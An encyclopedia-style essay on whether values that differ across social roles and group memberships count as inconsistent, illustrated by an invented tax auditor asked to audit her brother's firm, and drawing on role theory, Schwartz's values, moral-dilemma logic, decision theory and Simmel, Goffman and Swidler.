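# Inconsistent values across social roles and group memberships

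## Roles, groups and values: what the question asks

Most people hold several social roles and belong to several groups, and what they treat as important can change from one to the next. A manager who pays the best performers most may insist on equal shares for her children. Sociologists, psychologists, philosophers and choice theorists have studied such differences, and they disagree about whether to call them inconsistent.

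Mara, an invented example, is a tax auditor, a sister and a member of a close congregation. At work she values impartiality and gives every firm's books the same scrutiny, whoever owns the firm. With her family she values loyalty, and in her congregation she values settling disputes privately, without courts or officials. For years these values do not conflict. She audits strangers, lends her brother money without asking what it is for, and helps two fellow members make up a quarrel over a fence. Then she is assigned to audit her brother's firm, and he belongs to the same congregation. As an auditor she should treat him like anyone else, but as his sister she should protect him, or at least warn him. Their fellow members would expect him to pay what he owes quietly and the matter to end there.

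Many tax offices would require Mara to declare the relationship and hand the audit to a colleague. She would still have to decide whether to tell her brother what auditors look for, and what to answer when the colleague asks her about his cash sales.

### Roles and groups

A role is a social position with expectations about how its holder should act. Sociologists often separate the position from the expectations. The anthropologist Ralph Linton used "status" for the position, with its rights and obligations, and "role" for the behaviour that responds to other people's expectations of whoever holds it. In his account, each person has many statuses and each status has one role. Merton argued in *The Role-Set* that a single status instead brings an array of role relationships, which he called the role set. Mara's post ties her to the taxpayers she audits, her supervisor, other auditors and the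 judges who hear appeals, and these people do not all want the same thing from her. Her status set is all the positions she holds, including auditor, sister, congregation member, and no doubt neighbour and voter. Outside sociology, "role" usually covers both the position and its expectations, so being an auditor is one role, and the role set consists of the relationships within it.

Group membership means belonging to a collection of people who see themselves, and whom others see, as of one kind. It need not involve duties to anyone in particular. A French citizen shares her nationality with millions of people she will never meet. The social psychologist Henri Tajfel used the term social identity for the part of the self-concept that comes from knowing that one belongs to a group, together with the value and feeling one attaches to belonging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social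 Norms* (2011) adds that a person can belong to a group by accident, and that she identifies with it only when membership becomes part of who she is. Mara may hardly think about her nationality but would find it hard to describe herself without mentioning her congregation.

Roles and memberships overlap. A congregation expects things of its members, so "member" is also a role, and a family is a group in which "sister" is a position. For most purposes the overlap doesn't matter, because roles and memberships raise the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone may be a worker, a parent, a friend and a party member at once, with rules of proper behaviour for each, and that theories that explain conformity by social identity do not make clear what she will do when those rules conflict.

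### Practices, norms and values

The statement "Mara's congregation settles disputes privately" could describe a practice, a norm or a value, and what we can conclude about Mara depends on which one it describes.

A practice is something people in a group regularly do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which nearly everyone does without caring whether others do it. If members take their quarrels to the elders only because the elders are quick and free, and nobody minds when someone hires a lawyer instead, then private settlement is merely a practice.

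A norm is a shared standard of conduct that people uphold by approval and disapproval. There is no agreed definition, but according to the encyclopedia entry *Norms*, many definitions share three parts: a rule that prescribes or forbids some behaviour, sanctions from other people, and recognition by the group, whose members feel entitled to enforce the rule. The sanction can be a fine or a cold look. The rule can be unwritten, and Setman and Kelly (2020) note that such rules range from bans on theft and promise-breaking to how close one may stand to someone in conversation. The role of sanctions is open to dispute, since anthropologists have described norms without any. Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, instead treat accountability as central, so that where a norm exists, people may praise or blame one another by it. In Mara's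 congregation, for example, a member who sues another is expected to explain why.

A norm can exist even when hardly anyone visibly follows it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that starving hunters among the Ik people hunted alone to avoid having to share their prey. Evading a norm of reciprocity in this way makes sense only if they recognised it. Norms also differ from private conviction. On the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, people prefer to follow a social norm provided they expect others to follow it and believe others think it ought to be followed. Mara could meet both conditions and keep every quarrel out of court for thirty years without caring about private settlement. Her conduct would then differ between the office and the congregation, though her values might not.

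A value is an abstract goal that a person uses to guide conduct and ranks against other such goals. This is close to the definition of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory was the most commonly used model of values in the literature reviewed in *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a scoping review. Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* defines values as "desirable, trans-situational goals, varying in importance" that serve as guiding principles in people's lives. They are beliefs tied to emotion, and people use them as standards for judging actions, policies, other people and events. Unlike norms, which usually concern a specific act or situation, values are abstract, and each person ranks them by priority. For example, "Do not sue a fellow member" is a norm, and the value behind it might be respect for tradition, or the welfare of the people who would have to go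 on living side by side after the trial.

### Schwartz's ten values

Schwartz derives ten basic values from three requirements of human life: people's biological needs, the need to coordinate with others, and the survival and welfare of groups. Conformity, for instance, arises because groups last only if their members restrain impulses that would hurt others.

| Value | Goal | Side of the circle |
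|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards of competence | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
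| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of acts likely to upset others or violate expectations | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people with whom one is in frequent contact | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |

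The table lists the values in their order around a circle, which closes with universalism next to self-direction. Tradition and conformity share one wedge. Values close together on the circle have similar motives, and those far apart have conflicting ones. Achievement lies across from benevolence because seeking personal success often gets in the way of helping people who need it, and it lies next to power because success and social power reinforce each other. Two dimensions summarise the circle: openness to change versus conservation, and self-enhancement (the pursuit of one's own interests) versus self-transcendence (concern for the interests of others).

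Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from samples in 67 nations. People differ a great deal in how they rank the ten values, but the pattern of which values are compatible and which conflict is much the same. Researchers in 18 countries added items that they thought the survey had missed, and these fit within the existing ten values. This is some evidence that the list is complete, though Schwartz grants that no test could be definitive. The number ten depends partly on how one divides the circular continuum of values, which Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues later divided into 19 in *Refining the theory of basic individual values*.

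Mara's commitments are not named on Schwartz's list, but they are easy to place. Family loyalty belongs under benevolence, which is concern for people close to her. Impartiality is nearest to universalism, which is concern for everyone. Private settlement, if she values it as her congregation's way, falls under tradition, with some conformity and benevolence mixed in. These values are all neighbors on Schwartz's circle, which means that her motives are compatible under his model. She would probably look more divided if she prized power at work and universalism in her congregation. Her commitments conflict because, in her situation, concern for everyone and concern for her brother call for different acts. The circle describes which goals tend to conflict across many people and many acts, so it is not enough to determine whether one person's roles will conflict.

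The word "trans-situational" raises a further difficulty. If values apply across situations and form one order of priority, it seems that Mara should rank impartiality against loyalty once and use that ranking both at the office and at the family dinner. Schwartz (2022), in *Understanding values*, does not require this. He writes that people can and do pursue competing values in different acts, at different times and in different settings, though not in a single act. He also observes that people are seldom aware of their values until an action has conflicting implications for things they cherish, which would explain why Mara had no reason to notice anything before the audit.

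In his theory, roles mainly influence a person's single ranking of values. People tend to give more importance to values that their circumstances let them attain and less to those that their circumstances block, so a job with freedom of choice makes self-direction matter more. The reverse is true of power and security, which people want more when they lack them. A person whose job has changed her ranking still has one ranking, which is different from having several at the same time, one for each role. Daniel, Schiefer and Knafo (2012), in *One and Not the Same*, allow for several rankings by separating two meanings of "trans-situational", so that a value can apply in every context while its importance varies from one context to another.

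### Conflict within a role and between roles

Suppose Mara's supervisor wants her to close forty files a month, while the lawyers who defend her findings in court want each file watertight. These demands conflict within her role set as an auditor, and she cannot satisfy both. Her brother's audit creates a conflict between roles, because people expect different things of an auditor and a sister. EBSCO's *Role Conflict and Role Strain* uses "role conflict" only for clashes between roles and "role strain" for competing demands within one, whereas organisational psychologists speak of inter-role and intra-role conflict. Allen (2012) credits the term "inter-role conflict" to Robert Kahn and colleagues, who studied stress in organisations in the 1960s.

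Greenhaus and Beutell, in *Sources of Conflict Between Work and Family Roles*, distinguish three kinds of conflict between roles. In conflicts of time, hours spent on one role are unavailable for the other. In conflicts of strain, one role leaves a person too worn out for the other. In conflicts of behaviour, the conduct that one role requires makes it hard to meet the requirements of the other. Much research on work and family starts from the idea, which Allen traces to the sociologist William Goode, that people have limited time, energy and attention and run short as their roles multiply. Mara's conflict is one of behaviour, so more time or rest would not help her.

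Role conflict is also separate from a difference in values. A nurse whose shift falls on the evening of her son's school play has a role conflict, even though she may put care for others first both at the hospital and at home. Before the audit, Mara had different priorities in different roles but no conflict between them.

### Three questions about Mara

Mara may have three rankings of values that contradict one another, or one ranking that gives different results in different circumstances. Whether her values are inconsistent depends on what counts as an inconsistency and on how much people's values shift between roles, which researchers have measured.

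Inconsistent values may or may not be a defect in the person who holds them. If they are, the defect could be one of rationality, as holding contradictory beliefs is often thought to be, or of integrity, as when people say that someone is one person at work and another at home.

A description of Mara's values could record one list or several. She will give one list if she is asked in a survey what matters most to her in life, but she may give three if she is asked "as an auditor", "as a sister" and "as a member of your congregation". Those three lists would contain role-indexed values, which are values whose importance she states for a role. Averaging them would produce a ranking that she perhaps doesn't follow in any of her roles, while keeping them separate doesn't settle which list should guide her when her brother's file arrives.

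The literature contains two broad answers. On the first view, a person's values should fit together across all her roles, and Mara's failed to do so even before the audit. On the second, anyone who takes part in several communities will live by several standards, so Mara's differences between roles are an ordinary part of social life.

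## When a difference between roles is an inconsistency

People call a person's values inconsistent for at least five reasons, and all five could apply to Mara. She may act differently in two roles, weigh the same values differently, follow different norms, face demands that cannot all be met, or hold general judgments that contradict each other. Only the last is strictly a contradiction, because it involves two claims that cannot both be true.

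### Five uses of the word

At work, Mara sends a baker written questions about his missing receipts, but she lends her brother money without asking him anything. She may be acting on the same value both times. If that value is respect, she shows it to a taxpayer by asking formal questions he can answer on the record, but her brother would take the same questions as an insult.

A person's knowledge can also differ between roles while her value stays the same. *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) retells an example by the decision theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. A customer in an unfamiliar restaurant orders fish rather than steak. The waiter then mentions that the kitchen also has frog's legs and fried snails, and the customer changes his order to steak. He wanted a good dinner both times, but he thinks that only good restaurants serve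 frog's legs and snails, so he now trusts this one to cook a steak properly. Likewise, Mara may take her brother's word but ask the baker for something in writing because she knows her brother better.

She may instead care about both impartiality and loyalty everywhere, but give impartiality more weight at work and loyalty more weight at home. These weightings would contradict each other only if she claimed that each applied to her whole life.

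Her roles also have different norms. As an auditor she is expected to report undeclared income, and as a member of her congregation she is expected to take a quarrel with another member to the elders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* distinguishes general obligations, which people have simply because they are moral agents, from role-related obligations, which they have because of a position they hold. Lifeguards, for example, must help swimmers in distress when most bystanders need not. A lifeguard who also referees chess matches has two sets of duties that don't contradict each other.

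Mara cannot both report what she finds in her brother's file and shield him, but "she ought to report what she finds" and "she ought to shield him" can both be true. Even "she ought to report him" and "she ought not to report him" do not formally contradict each other, because the negation of the first is "it is not the case that she ought to report him". With some further principles about obligation, a contradiction does follow from such a case, and philosophers disagree about whether to accept those principles.

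Suppose Mara says "loyalty always comes first" at her nephew's christening and "impartiality always comes first" when she trains new auditors, and means both without qualification. If coming first means outranking every other value, the two statements can't both be true, because each value would have to outrank the other. Both could be false, since perhaps neither value always comes first. Mara would be contradicting herself even if nobody in her family had ever owed tax and she had never had to choose between the two values.

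### Marcus's test

In *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980), the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus argued that moral dilemmas are real but do not show that the principles behind them are inconsistent. She defined a set of rules as "consistent if there is some possible world in which they ...", whatever circumstances arise in that world.

Until the audit, Mara could obey all her rules as an auditor, a sister and a member of her congregation. She no longer can, but she still could in a possible world without the audit, such as one where her brother teaches school and owns no firm. Her rules therefore remain consistent on Marcus's definition, and the conflict the audit created is not evidence that they were inconsistent all along.

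Only an unusual code fails the test. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man who thinks that he ought not to take part in any blood sport and also that he ought to go foxhunting. He could not obey both in any conceivable world. Mara would be close to his position if she held that one must treat everybody exactly alike in all of life and also that one must do more for a brother than for a stranger. She could obey both only if she had no brother. She avoids this conflict because her impartiality covers only official business.

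The test is therefore easy to pass, and passing it may not help the person much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a criminal defence lawyer who must keep her client's confidences and must also tell the court when the client commits perjury. Her duties are consistent because she could meet both in a possible world where no client lies under oath, but in the actual world clients sometimes do, and then she can't meet both.

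The test also misses one kind of inconsistency. It counts the rules "when loyalty and impartiality clash, act on loyalty" and "when loyalty and impartiality clash, act on impartiality" as consistent, because nobody can break either rule in a world where the two never clash. Yet nobody can follow both rules when a clash does occur. Marcus's definition applies to rules for acting, so it doesn't detect a contradiction between judgments of importance, such as Mara's remarks at the christening and at the training session. Ordinary logic is enough to detect that kind of contradiction.

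### Williams on conflict and regret

*Ethical Consistency* (Williams, 1965) compares moral conflicts with conflicts of belief and conflicts of desire. Suppose Mara believes that her brother's shop was closed last Monday and also that he served customers there that day. When she notices that both can't be true, she has a reason to give one up, and once she learns that the shop was open, she has no reason to miss her old belief. But suppose she wants to spend August at the sea and also wants to spend it with her mother in the mountains. Learning that she can't do both gives her no reason to think either desire was a mistake, and she may go to the sea and still miss the mountains. Williams thought that obligations are like desires in this way. A person can decide which obligation to act on and may still regret not meeting the other.

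One of Williams's examples involves two roles. A goddess is holding up Agamemnon's fleet at Aulis, and a seer tells him that he must sacrifice his daughter to satisfy her. As a commander he ought to kill his daughter, and as a father he ought not to. According to Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, Williams thought that this "ought and ought not" wording hides where the conflict comes from. He restated it as two separate obligations, to further the expedition and to refrain from the killing, which the facts prevent Agamemnon from meeting together. If no goddess had delayed the fleet, he could have met both. We can restate Mara's case in the same way. She ought to treat all audits alike and she ought to protect her brother, and these obligations conflict because her office happens to have picked his firm.

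The restatement doesn't remove every threat of contradiction. Let A stand for reporting what she finds and B for shielding her brother:

1. Mara ought to do A.
2. Mara ought to do B.
3. Mara cannot do both A and B.
4. If someone ought to do each of two things, she ought to do both. (Philosophers call this the agglomeration principle.)
5. If someone ought to do something, she can do it.

Statements 1, 2 and 4 imply that Mara ought to do both A and B, while 3 and 5 imply that it is not the case that she ought to do both. Williams gave up agglomeration. He observed that people aware of being in such a conflict think they ought to do each of the two things, but don't think they ought to do both.

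Beirlaen objects that people need agglomeration for everyday reasoning. Suppose Smith's country requires him either to fight in the army or to perform some other service, and as a pacifist he ought not to fight. It plainly follows that he ought to perform the other service, but we can derive this only by combining his two obligations. Beirlaen therefore proposes that obligations combine only when the person can fulfil both. If Mara ought to finish a report on Friday and visit the elders on Sunday, then she ought to do both, while her obligations to report her brother and to shield him stay separate. This seems better than rejecting agglomeration altogether, since it blocks the inference only where it causes trouble.

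A second argument doesn't use agglomeration. If doing B rules out doing A, which is reporting her brother, and Mara ought to do B, then it seems that she ought not to do A. But she also ought to do A, so A is both obligatory and forbidden, and most systems of deontic logic, the logic of obligation, don't allow an act to be both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the principles in this argument are harder to deny than those in the argument from agglomeration. Many defenders of dilemmas reject the step from "she ought to do B" to "she ought not to do A", while opponents conclude that there are no genuine dilemmas.

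The opponents can agree that Mara's roles conflict but hold that one obligation overrides the other, just as the duty to protect people from harm overrides the duty to return a borrowed weapon to a friend who has lost his mind. If her duty as an auditor overrides her duty as a sister here, then all things considered she ought to fulfill only the first, and no contradiction arises.

On this view her regret needs another explanation. Williams took regret as a sign that the obligation someone did not act on was still in force, but people can regret what they were right to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an army medic who must amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic, and who intensely regrets the pain without thinking that she has done wrong. Guilt would be better evidence of a dilemma, because it includes the belief that one has done wrong. But insisting that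 Mara ought to feel guilty whichever way she chooses assumes that she faces a dilemma. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) points out that one might owe an apology even after doing the right thing, so owing one does not prove that there was a dilemma either. Fives (2024) argues that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a defeated reason.

These objections weaken regret as evidence of dilemmas, but they mostly don't affect the comparison with desire. If Mara reports her brother and feels awful about it, she still cares about loyalty, and she doesn't need to revise her values the way she would revise a false belief about his opening hours.

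### Writing the role into the value

The contradiction between unqualified judgments is also easy to remove by naming the role in each. "Impartiality matters most to Mara" and "loyalty matters most to Mara" cannot both be true, but impartiality can matter most to her as an auditor and loyalty as a sister. These are role-indexed values, and the phrase "as an auditor" or "as a sister" is the index. Similarly, "it is raining" and "it is not raining" are compatible if one report comes from Lyon and the other from Oslo.

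The index "as an auditor" has to stay in place. Impartiality matters most to Mara as an auditor, and she is an auditor, but it does not follow that impartiality matters most to her overall. The same reasoning would show that loyalty matters most to her because she is a sister, and the contradiction would return.

Economists make a similar move when someone's choices appear to break a rule of consistency. Their standard theory assigns exactly one set of choices to each set of available options. Suppose Mara can query her brother's cash sales or let them pass. She would query them as an auditor, but she lets them pass at the dinner table. Because she chooses differently from the same options, the theory cannot describe her choices until the options include the role in which she is choosing. Bhattacharyya and colleagues mention a more ordinary case, a diner who takes cold salad in warm weather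 and hot soup in cold weather, and whose choices look erratic only if we leave out the weather.

A better-known example comes from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen. At a party, a guest finds several pears and one apple on the fruit tray, and takes a pear. Had there been two apples, he would have taken an apple. This breaks Chernoff's condition, one of the weakest conditions in the theory, which says that someone who rejects an option in favor of another should not choose the rejected one when more options are added. But the guest has a good reason, since it is rude to take the last fruit of its kind. If we describe his options as "taking the last apple" and "taking an apple when another remains", he no longer breaks the condition.

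### Why anyone can pass with enough indices

Unfortunately, this remedy works for everybody. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, discusses two examples that show the problem. Maurice, whom the philosopher John Broome invented, prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. His preferences run in a circle, which breaks the requirement of transitivity: anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z should prefer X to Z. Maurice explains that cities bore him and mountains frighten him, but that turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. He therefore distinguishes two ways of staying at home, and his order of preference becomes:

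home after turning down Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home after turning down mountaineering

The preferences are then no longer circular. Herb, by contrast, wants only the highest return on his money, but he prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. This seems plainly irrational. Yet he too can split an option, into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", and then rank all his options from best to worst. Anyone with circular preferences can do the same, so if every split is allowed, transitivity no longer rules out any preferences.

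Bhattacharyya and colleagues reach the same result for choices. If the description of each option includes the whole set of available options, then no option appears in two different sets. Without a shared option to compare across sets, it is logically impossible to violate a consistency condition.

Roles can be abused in the same way. A colleague of Mara's might examine every firm strictly except those that send him wine at Christmas. He could say that he values impartiality most as an auditor of firms that send no wine, and gratitude most as an auditor of firms that do. These statements don't contradict each other. If he may index his values in this way, we learn nothing about anyone's values by calling them consistent. But banning indices would force Mara to give up distinctions between office and family that most people consider sensible.

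### What justifies an index

Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. The guest's choice of a pear makes sense given his manners, and would be puzzling if he had none. Even a complete record of Mara's conduct at work and at home would therefore not be enough to decide whether she is inconsistent, because we would also need to know what she was trying to do.

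Bhattacharyya and colleagues turn this into a method. Before testing anyone's choices, the theorist states which occasions of choosing an option count as the same, based on the features that matter to the chooser. If all occasions count as the same, the usual test applies unchanged, and if no two do, everyone passes, so the useful cases lie in between. For Mara's norm of impartiality, dinner with her brother is a different kind of occasion from an audit, but auditing a bakery on Tuesday and a garage on Thursday are the same kind. If she goes easy on the garage, she can't excuse it by saying she was acting "as an auditor on Thursdays."

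They add that an observer can never be certain of having listed everything a person cares about. When someone's choices break a condition, either that person is incoherent or the observer has described the options badly. So anyone judging Mara can conclude only that she is incoherent if the account of her concerns is correct and complete.

One requirement for a concern to count is that Mara herself would endorse the index on reflection. Mamou (2018) reports in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* that the philosopher James Dreier proposed something like this for Maurice. On Dreier's view, Maurice is rational if he really cares about the difference between staying home after turning down Rome and staying home after turning down the mountains, and irrational if he merely failed to notice the circle. To find out, Dreier would ask him to imagine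 choosing between mountaineering and staying home after turning down Rome. Mamou objects that a single imagined choice may test the wrong distinction. His Mauricette has the same circle of preferences, but for her the special choice is between home and Rome, because she gets homesick in Italy when she knows she could have stayed home. Her distinction seems as good as Maurice's, but Dreier's question about mountaineering would not reveal it. It would be better to ask each person which distinction she is drawing and whether she endorses it on reflection.

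Mara would probably stand by "as an auditor", and she could tell her brother and her supervisor about it without embarrassment. Her colleague would not want to explain his policy on wine to either the firms or his employer, and he might drop it if he had to write it down. A test of endorsement therefore identifies inconsistency in people who are fooling themselves, but not in people who are shameless. Herb may reflect for a week and still endorse his feelings about Fiat, and a shameless auditor might defend the policy on wine.

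An index should therefore also come with a reason for the difference. People often ask for such reasons in everyday moral argument. Santa Clara University's *Consistency and Ethics* describes someone who claims the right to buy a home in any neighbourhood, but opposes the sale of the house next door to a group of people with intellectual disabilities. That person would need to name a difference between the two cases that justifies treating them differently. Broome sets a similar condition on splitting options, counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Mara can give a reason for her differing treatment, since taxpayers have a claim to equal treatment by the state and her brother has a claim on her affection that strangers lack. However, a firm does not gain a claim to a gentler audit by giving a bottle of wine.

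Requiring a reason also shows that one of Mara's own indices has a limit. As a member of her congregation, she favours settling disputes privately, and she has a reason to, because both parties have accepted the elders' authority and will go on living side by side. Her brother's unpaid tax is a debt to the public, most of whom never accepted that authority, so the reason does not apply to it, even though her fellow members may feel that it does.

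But it is hard to say in general what counts as a reason. Filipović changes Maurice's story so that he would spend his evening at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. To decide whether feeling silly justifies the distinction, we would have to know whether the feeling makes staying at home worse in a way that matters, which is close to what we were trying to find out.

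Broome argues more broadly in *Can a Humean be moderate?* that the moderate Humean position is unstable. Moderate Humeans, as he defines them, think that no single preference is irrational but that some patterns of preference are. Broome objects that judging a pattern requires first judging which distinctions a person may rationally care about. Mamou replies that decision theory assumes a description that includes everything relevant to the chooser, and does not provide a test of whether that description is legitimate. Even if this reply succeeds in defending the moderate Humean, someone still has to judge the description. Requiring reasons adds little to requiring endorsement if the reasons only need to satisfy Mara, but if they need to satisfy other people, calling her inconsistent is partly a criticism of what she values.

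Filipović thinks that no constraint on redescription will work, and suggests leaving the options as they are and accepting that requirements such as transitivity hold only within certain domains. Mara would then have to be consistent as an auditor and consistent as a sister, but not across the two roles. This is attractive, but we would still need a way to decide where a domain ends. The colleague could claim that firms that send wine form their own domain, and we would again want to know his reason.

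Mara also needs her indices to guide her when her roles meet. "As an auditor, impartiality; as a sister, loyalty" works well while each occasion calls for only one role. When her brother's file is on her desk, she is both auditor and sister, and the indexed values lead to two different answers. Some people's roles meet every day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Dr Kelekian, in Margaret Edson's play *Wit*, who is an oncologist, a researcher and a teacher of young doctors, all at the bedside of one patient. For him, the phrase "as a researcher" does not pick out a separate occasion.

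The index should cover the conflicts between roles that a person can foresee, but demanding a complete ranking of roles would be too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that neither general nor role-related obligations always prevail, and that even one principle can conflict with itself, as when a parent can save only one of two children. Mara might say that the auditor's standard decides any official matter, and that she will step aside when the matter concerns her family. With this rule, she knows what to do with the file, and she can give a reason for it that both her supervisor and her brother could understand.

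Failing this last requirement would make her values incomplete as guidance, not contradictory. If her indexed values gave no answer, or two answers, she could fill the gap without withdrawing anything she had said. Her rule about stepping aside is itself incomplete. Once she has handed over the audit, she is no longer the auditor of her brother's firm. If her colleague then asks her about her brother's cash sales, she has to decide whether "as an auditor" still covers her answer.

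## Why social life gives one person several standards

Mara could go for years without deciding when the standards she holds "as an auditor" apply, because the people who hold her to each of her standards seldom meet. Several sociologists regard this situation as normal for anyone in a large society. They argue that people belong to groups with different members and purposes, that each group upholds its own standards, and that becoming a competent adult includes learning which standard applies where.

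### Simmel's intersecting circles

The German sociologist Georg Simmel compared the groups a person belongs to with coordinates. If we know only that Mara is an auditor, we know little about her, because thousands of other people are auditors too. Once we add her family, her congregation and the choir she sings in, hardly anyone else fits the description. If people could join any of ten associations independently, there would be 1,024 possible combinations of memberships. As Mara joins more groups, each one does less to determine who she is.

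This works only if the groups cut across one another. A medieval craftsman could belong to a league of guilds only through his own guild, according to *The Social Theory of Georg Simmel*, Nicholas Spykman's English adaptation of Simmel's work. Simmel called such circles concentric. Belonging to the league did not distinguish the craftsman any further than belonging to the guild did. In Spykman's account, the medieval group also claimed the whole person and supported him as a whole in return, whereas modern associations usually limit what they can ask of a member. Mara's office, for example, can set rules for how she treats taxpayers but not for how she prays.

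Simmel's contrasting case is the Catholic priest. In Spykman's account, a man who enters the priesthood gives up his former associations, and celibacy keeps him from forming the strong ties of marriage. The priesthood is his only circle and absorbs him entirely, so he is much less likely than Mara to face a demand from outside it that he also accepts.

Social circles tend to develop their own standards. Simmel gave the examples of family honour, military honour and the honour of businessmen. Spykman's adaptation treats these as signs of a close-knit group, in which one member's disgrace counts against all of them. If an officer goes into trade, the hard bargaining his fellow merchants admire might embarrass his regiment. Simmel also described a mother who sides with her son in a quarrel with his wife, but on another occasion sides with the wife as a fellow woman.

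Simmel expected several memberships to cause inner conflict, but he also thought they could make a person more aware of being one person. *The Social Theory of Georg Simmel* describes the two effects as supporting each other, because someone can feel torn between groups only if she is a single individual, and reconciling their demands makes her notice that she is. Someone who marries, for example, gains a second family, with wider interests and more people to satisfy, and has to assert herself more. This is plausible, but it doesn't predict whether a given person's memberships will strengthen or divide her, so almost any outcome would fit.

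How much the circles overlap also matters. In small, homogeneous societies, people meet many of the same people in every group, and LSU's *Georg Simmel's Theory of Intersecting Social Circles* notes that their roles then tend to reinforce one another. In large, specialised societies, the groups share few members. But reinforcement presumably requires the groups to agree about what to do. If Mara audited a village where every taxpayer was a cousin or a fellow worshipper, she would face her present difficulty every week. She has avoided it so far because she works in a city and most of the firms she audits belong to strangers.

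### How people keep clashes rare

Merton wondered why there is so little conflict within a role set. A schoolteacher's pupils, their parents, other teachers and the school board all want different things from the teacher, yet most teachers cope most of the time. Merton described several mechanisms that help them do so.

How hard conflicting demands are to handle depends partly on the people making them. They don't all care equally about what the teacher does, so she can disappoint the less interested ones without much consequence. They also differ in power, and when powerful people disagree, they may block one another and leave her freer than either would like. Once they see that their demands conflict, they may have to settle the conflict themselves. For example, Mara's supervisor expects her to meet a monthly quota, while the lawyers want watertight files. If she lets each side believe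 that only she is at fault, she will fail one of them every month. She can instead put both demands in one email, so that the supervisor and the lawyers have to argue with each other.

Other mechanisms depend on the person who faces the conflicting demands. People in the same position can support one another, as when a professional association writes a code that its members can cite against an unreasonable client. A person can also end a relationship with someone who makes impossible demands, but this is seldom practical. A teacher, for example, can't dismiss a student's parents.

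Insulation from observation is the mechanism that matters most for Mara. Nobody in a role set sees everything that the holder of the role does. A teacher can be stern in the classroom and doubtful in the staff meeting because parents are not present in the first and pupils are not present in the second. Some professions protect this insulation by rule, such as the confidentiality rules for doctors and lawyers. But people cannot hold someone to account for what they cannot observe, so insulation helps corrupt auditors as well as careful ones.

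These mechanisms were meant to describe relationships within one status, but similar ones operate between statuses. Employers know that employees have families, and many give them leave after a death in the family. People also choose later roles partly by the values they learned in earlier ones, so a committed pacifist is unlikely to apply to the army. If Mara had thought loyalty to relatives should govern everything, she would probably not have become an auditor. We should therefore expect the roles people combine to clash less often than roles drawn at random.

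In *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959), Erving Goffman described how people maintain this separation from one encounter to the next. He compared social life to theatre, in which people perform for an audience in a "front region" and relax or prepare in a "back region". One of his illustrations, taken from George Orwell, is a waiter whose bearing changes as he goes from the kitchen into the dining room. Goffman used the term "audience segregation" for keeping the people who see someone in one role separate from those who see her in another. Mara does this without thinking when she takes her brother's calls in the corridor.

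Such performances can be sincere. Goffman allowed that a performer may believe in the part fully, not at all, or move between the two. If Mara presents herself differently to two audiences, that is therefore weak evidence that she values different things with each, and the same would be true if she followed different norms.

### When audiences meet

Audience segregation sometimes fails. Suppose Mara's supervisor comes to the christening as a neighbour's guest, and her brother jokes at the table that half his customers pay in cash. Mara needs a response that both men will accept, so she might laugh and ask about the cake. Goffman noted that people often handle such moments by switching to a performance that suits the newcomer. A bickering couple, for example, become polite and rather distant with each other when an acquaintance drops in.

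*When Social Worlds Collide* (Van Boven, Kruger, Savitsky and Gilovich, 2000) reports two studies of how well people manage different impressions in front of two audiences at once. In the first, participants acted as a studious nerd with one stranger and a fun-loving party animal with another, then met both strangers together. They largely kept up both images. Participants in the second study managed to convey a secret word to one listener while hiding it from another. In both studies, participants overestimated how well they had done.

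Charles Bond and colleagues reported a harder case in *Maintaining lies* (2004). Students described a teacher honestly to one peer and dishonestly to another, and then had to describe the same teacher to both peers at once. They hesitated, hedged, and came across as deceptive.

A difference between the tasks may explain the results. A person can be both studious and fond of parties, so some behaviour fits both images, but no honest description of a teacher can agree with two incompatible accounts of her. If so, Mara should find it fairly easy to be formal and warm in the same room, and much harder to face her supervisor and her brother together after telling one that impartiality always comes first and the other that loyalty does. The experiments can't establish this, because the participants played assigned parts with people they had just met and didn't risk losing a community such as a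 congregation if they did it badly.

### Swidler's repertoire

Simmel, Merton and Goffman attribute a person's different standards to different groups and audiences. The sociologist Ann Swidler argued that people would have several standards even without changing audiences, because any one culture contains many. In *Culture in Action* (1986), she compared culture to a tool kit of stories, symbols, habits and skills, from which people build what she called strategies of action. They use different tools for different problems, and the tools need not be consistent. She opposed the view that a culture shapes conduct by giving its members ultimate values to pursue.

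The two views differ most clearly when people's circumstances change, such as when they move to a new country. Swidler thought people more often keep the ways of acting they are good at and come to value goals that suit those skills. If ultimate values directed conduct, people would instead keep their goals and find new means to them. On Swidler's view, Mara may value impartiality partly because she is a good auditor.

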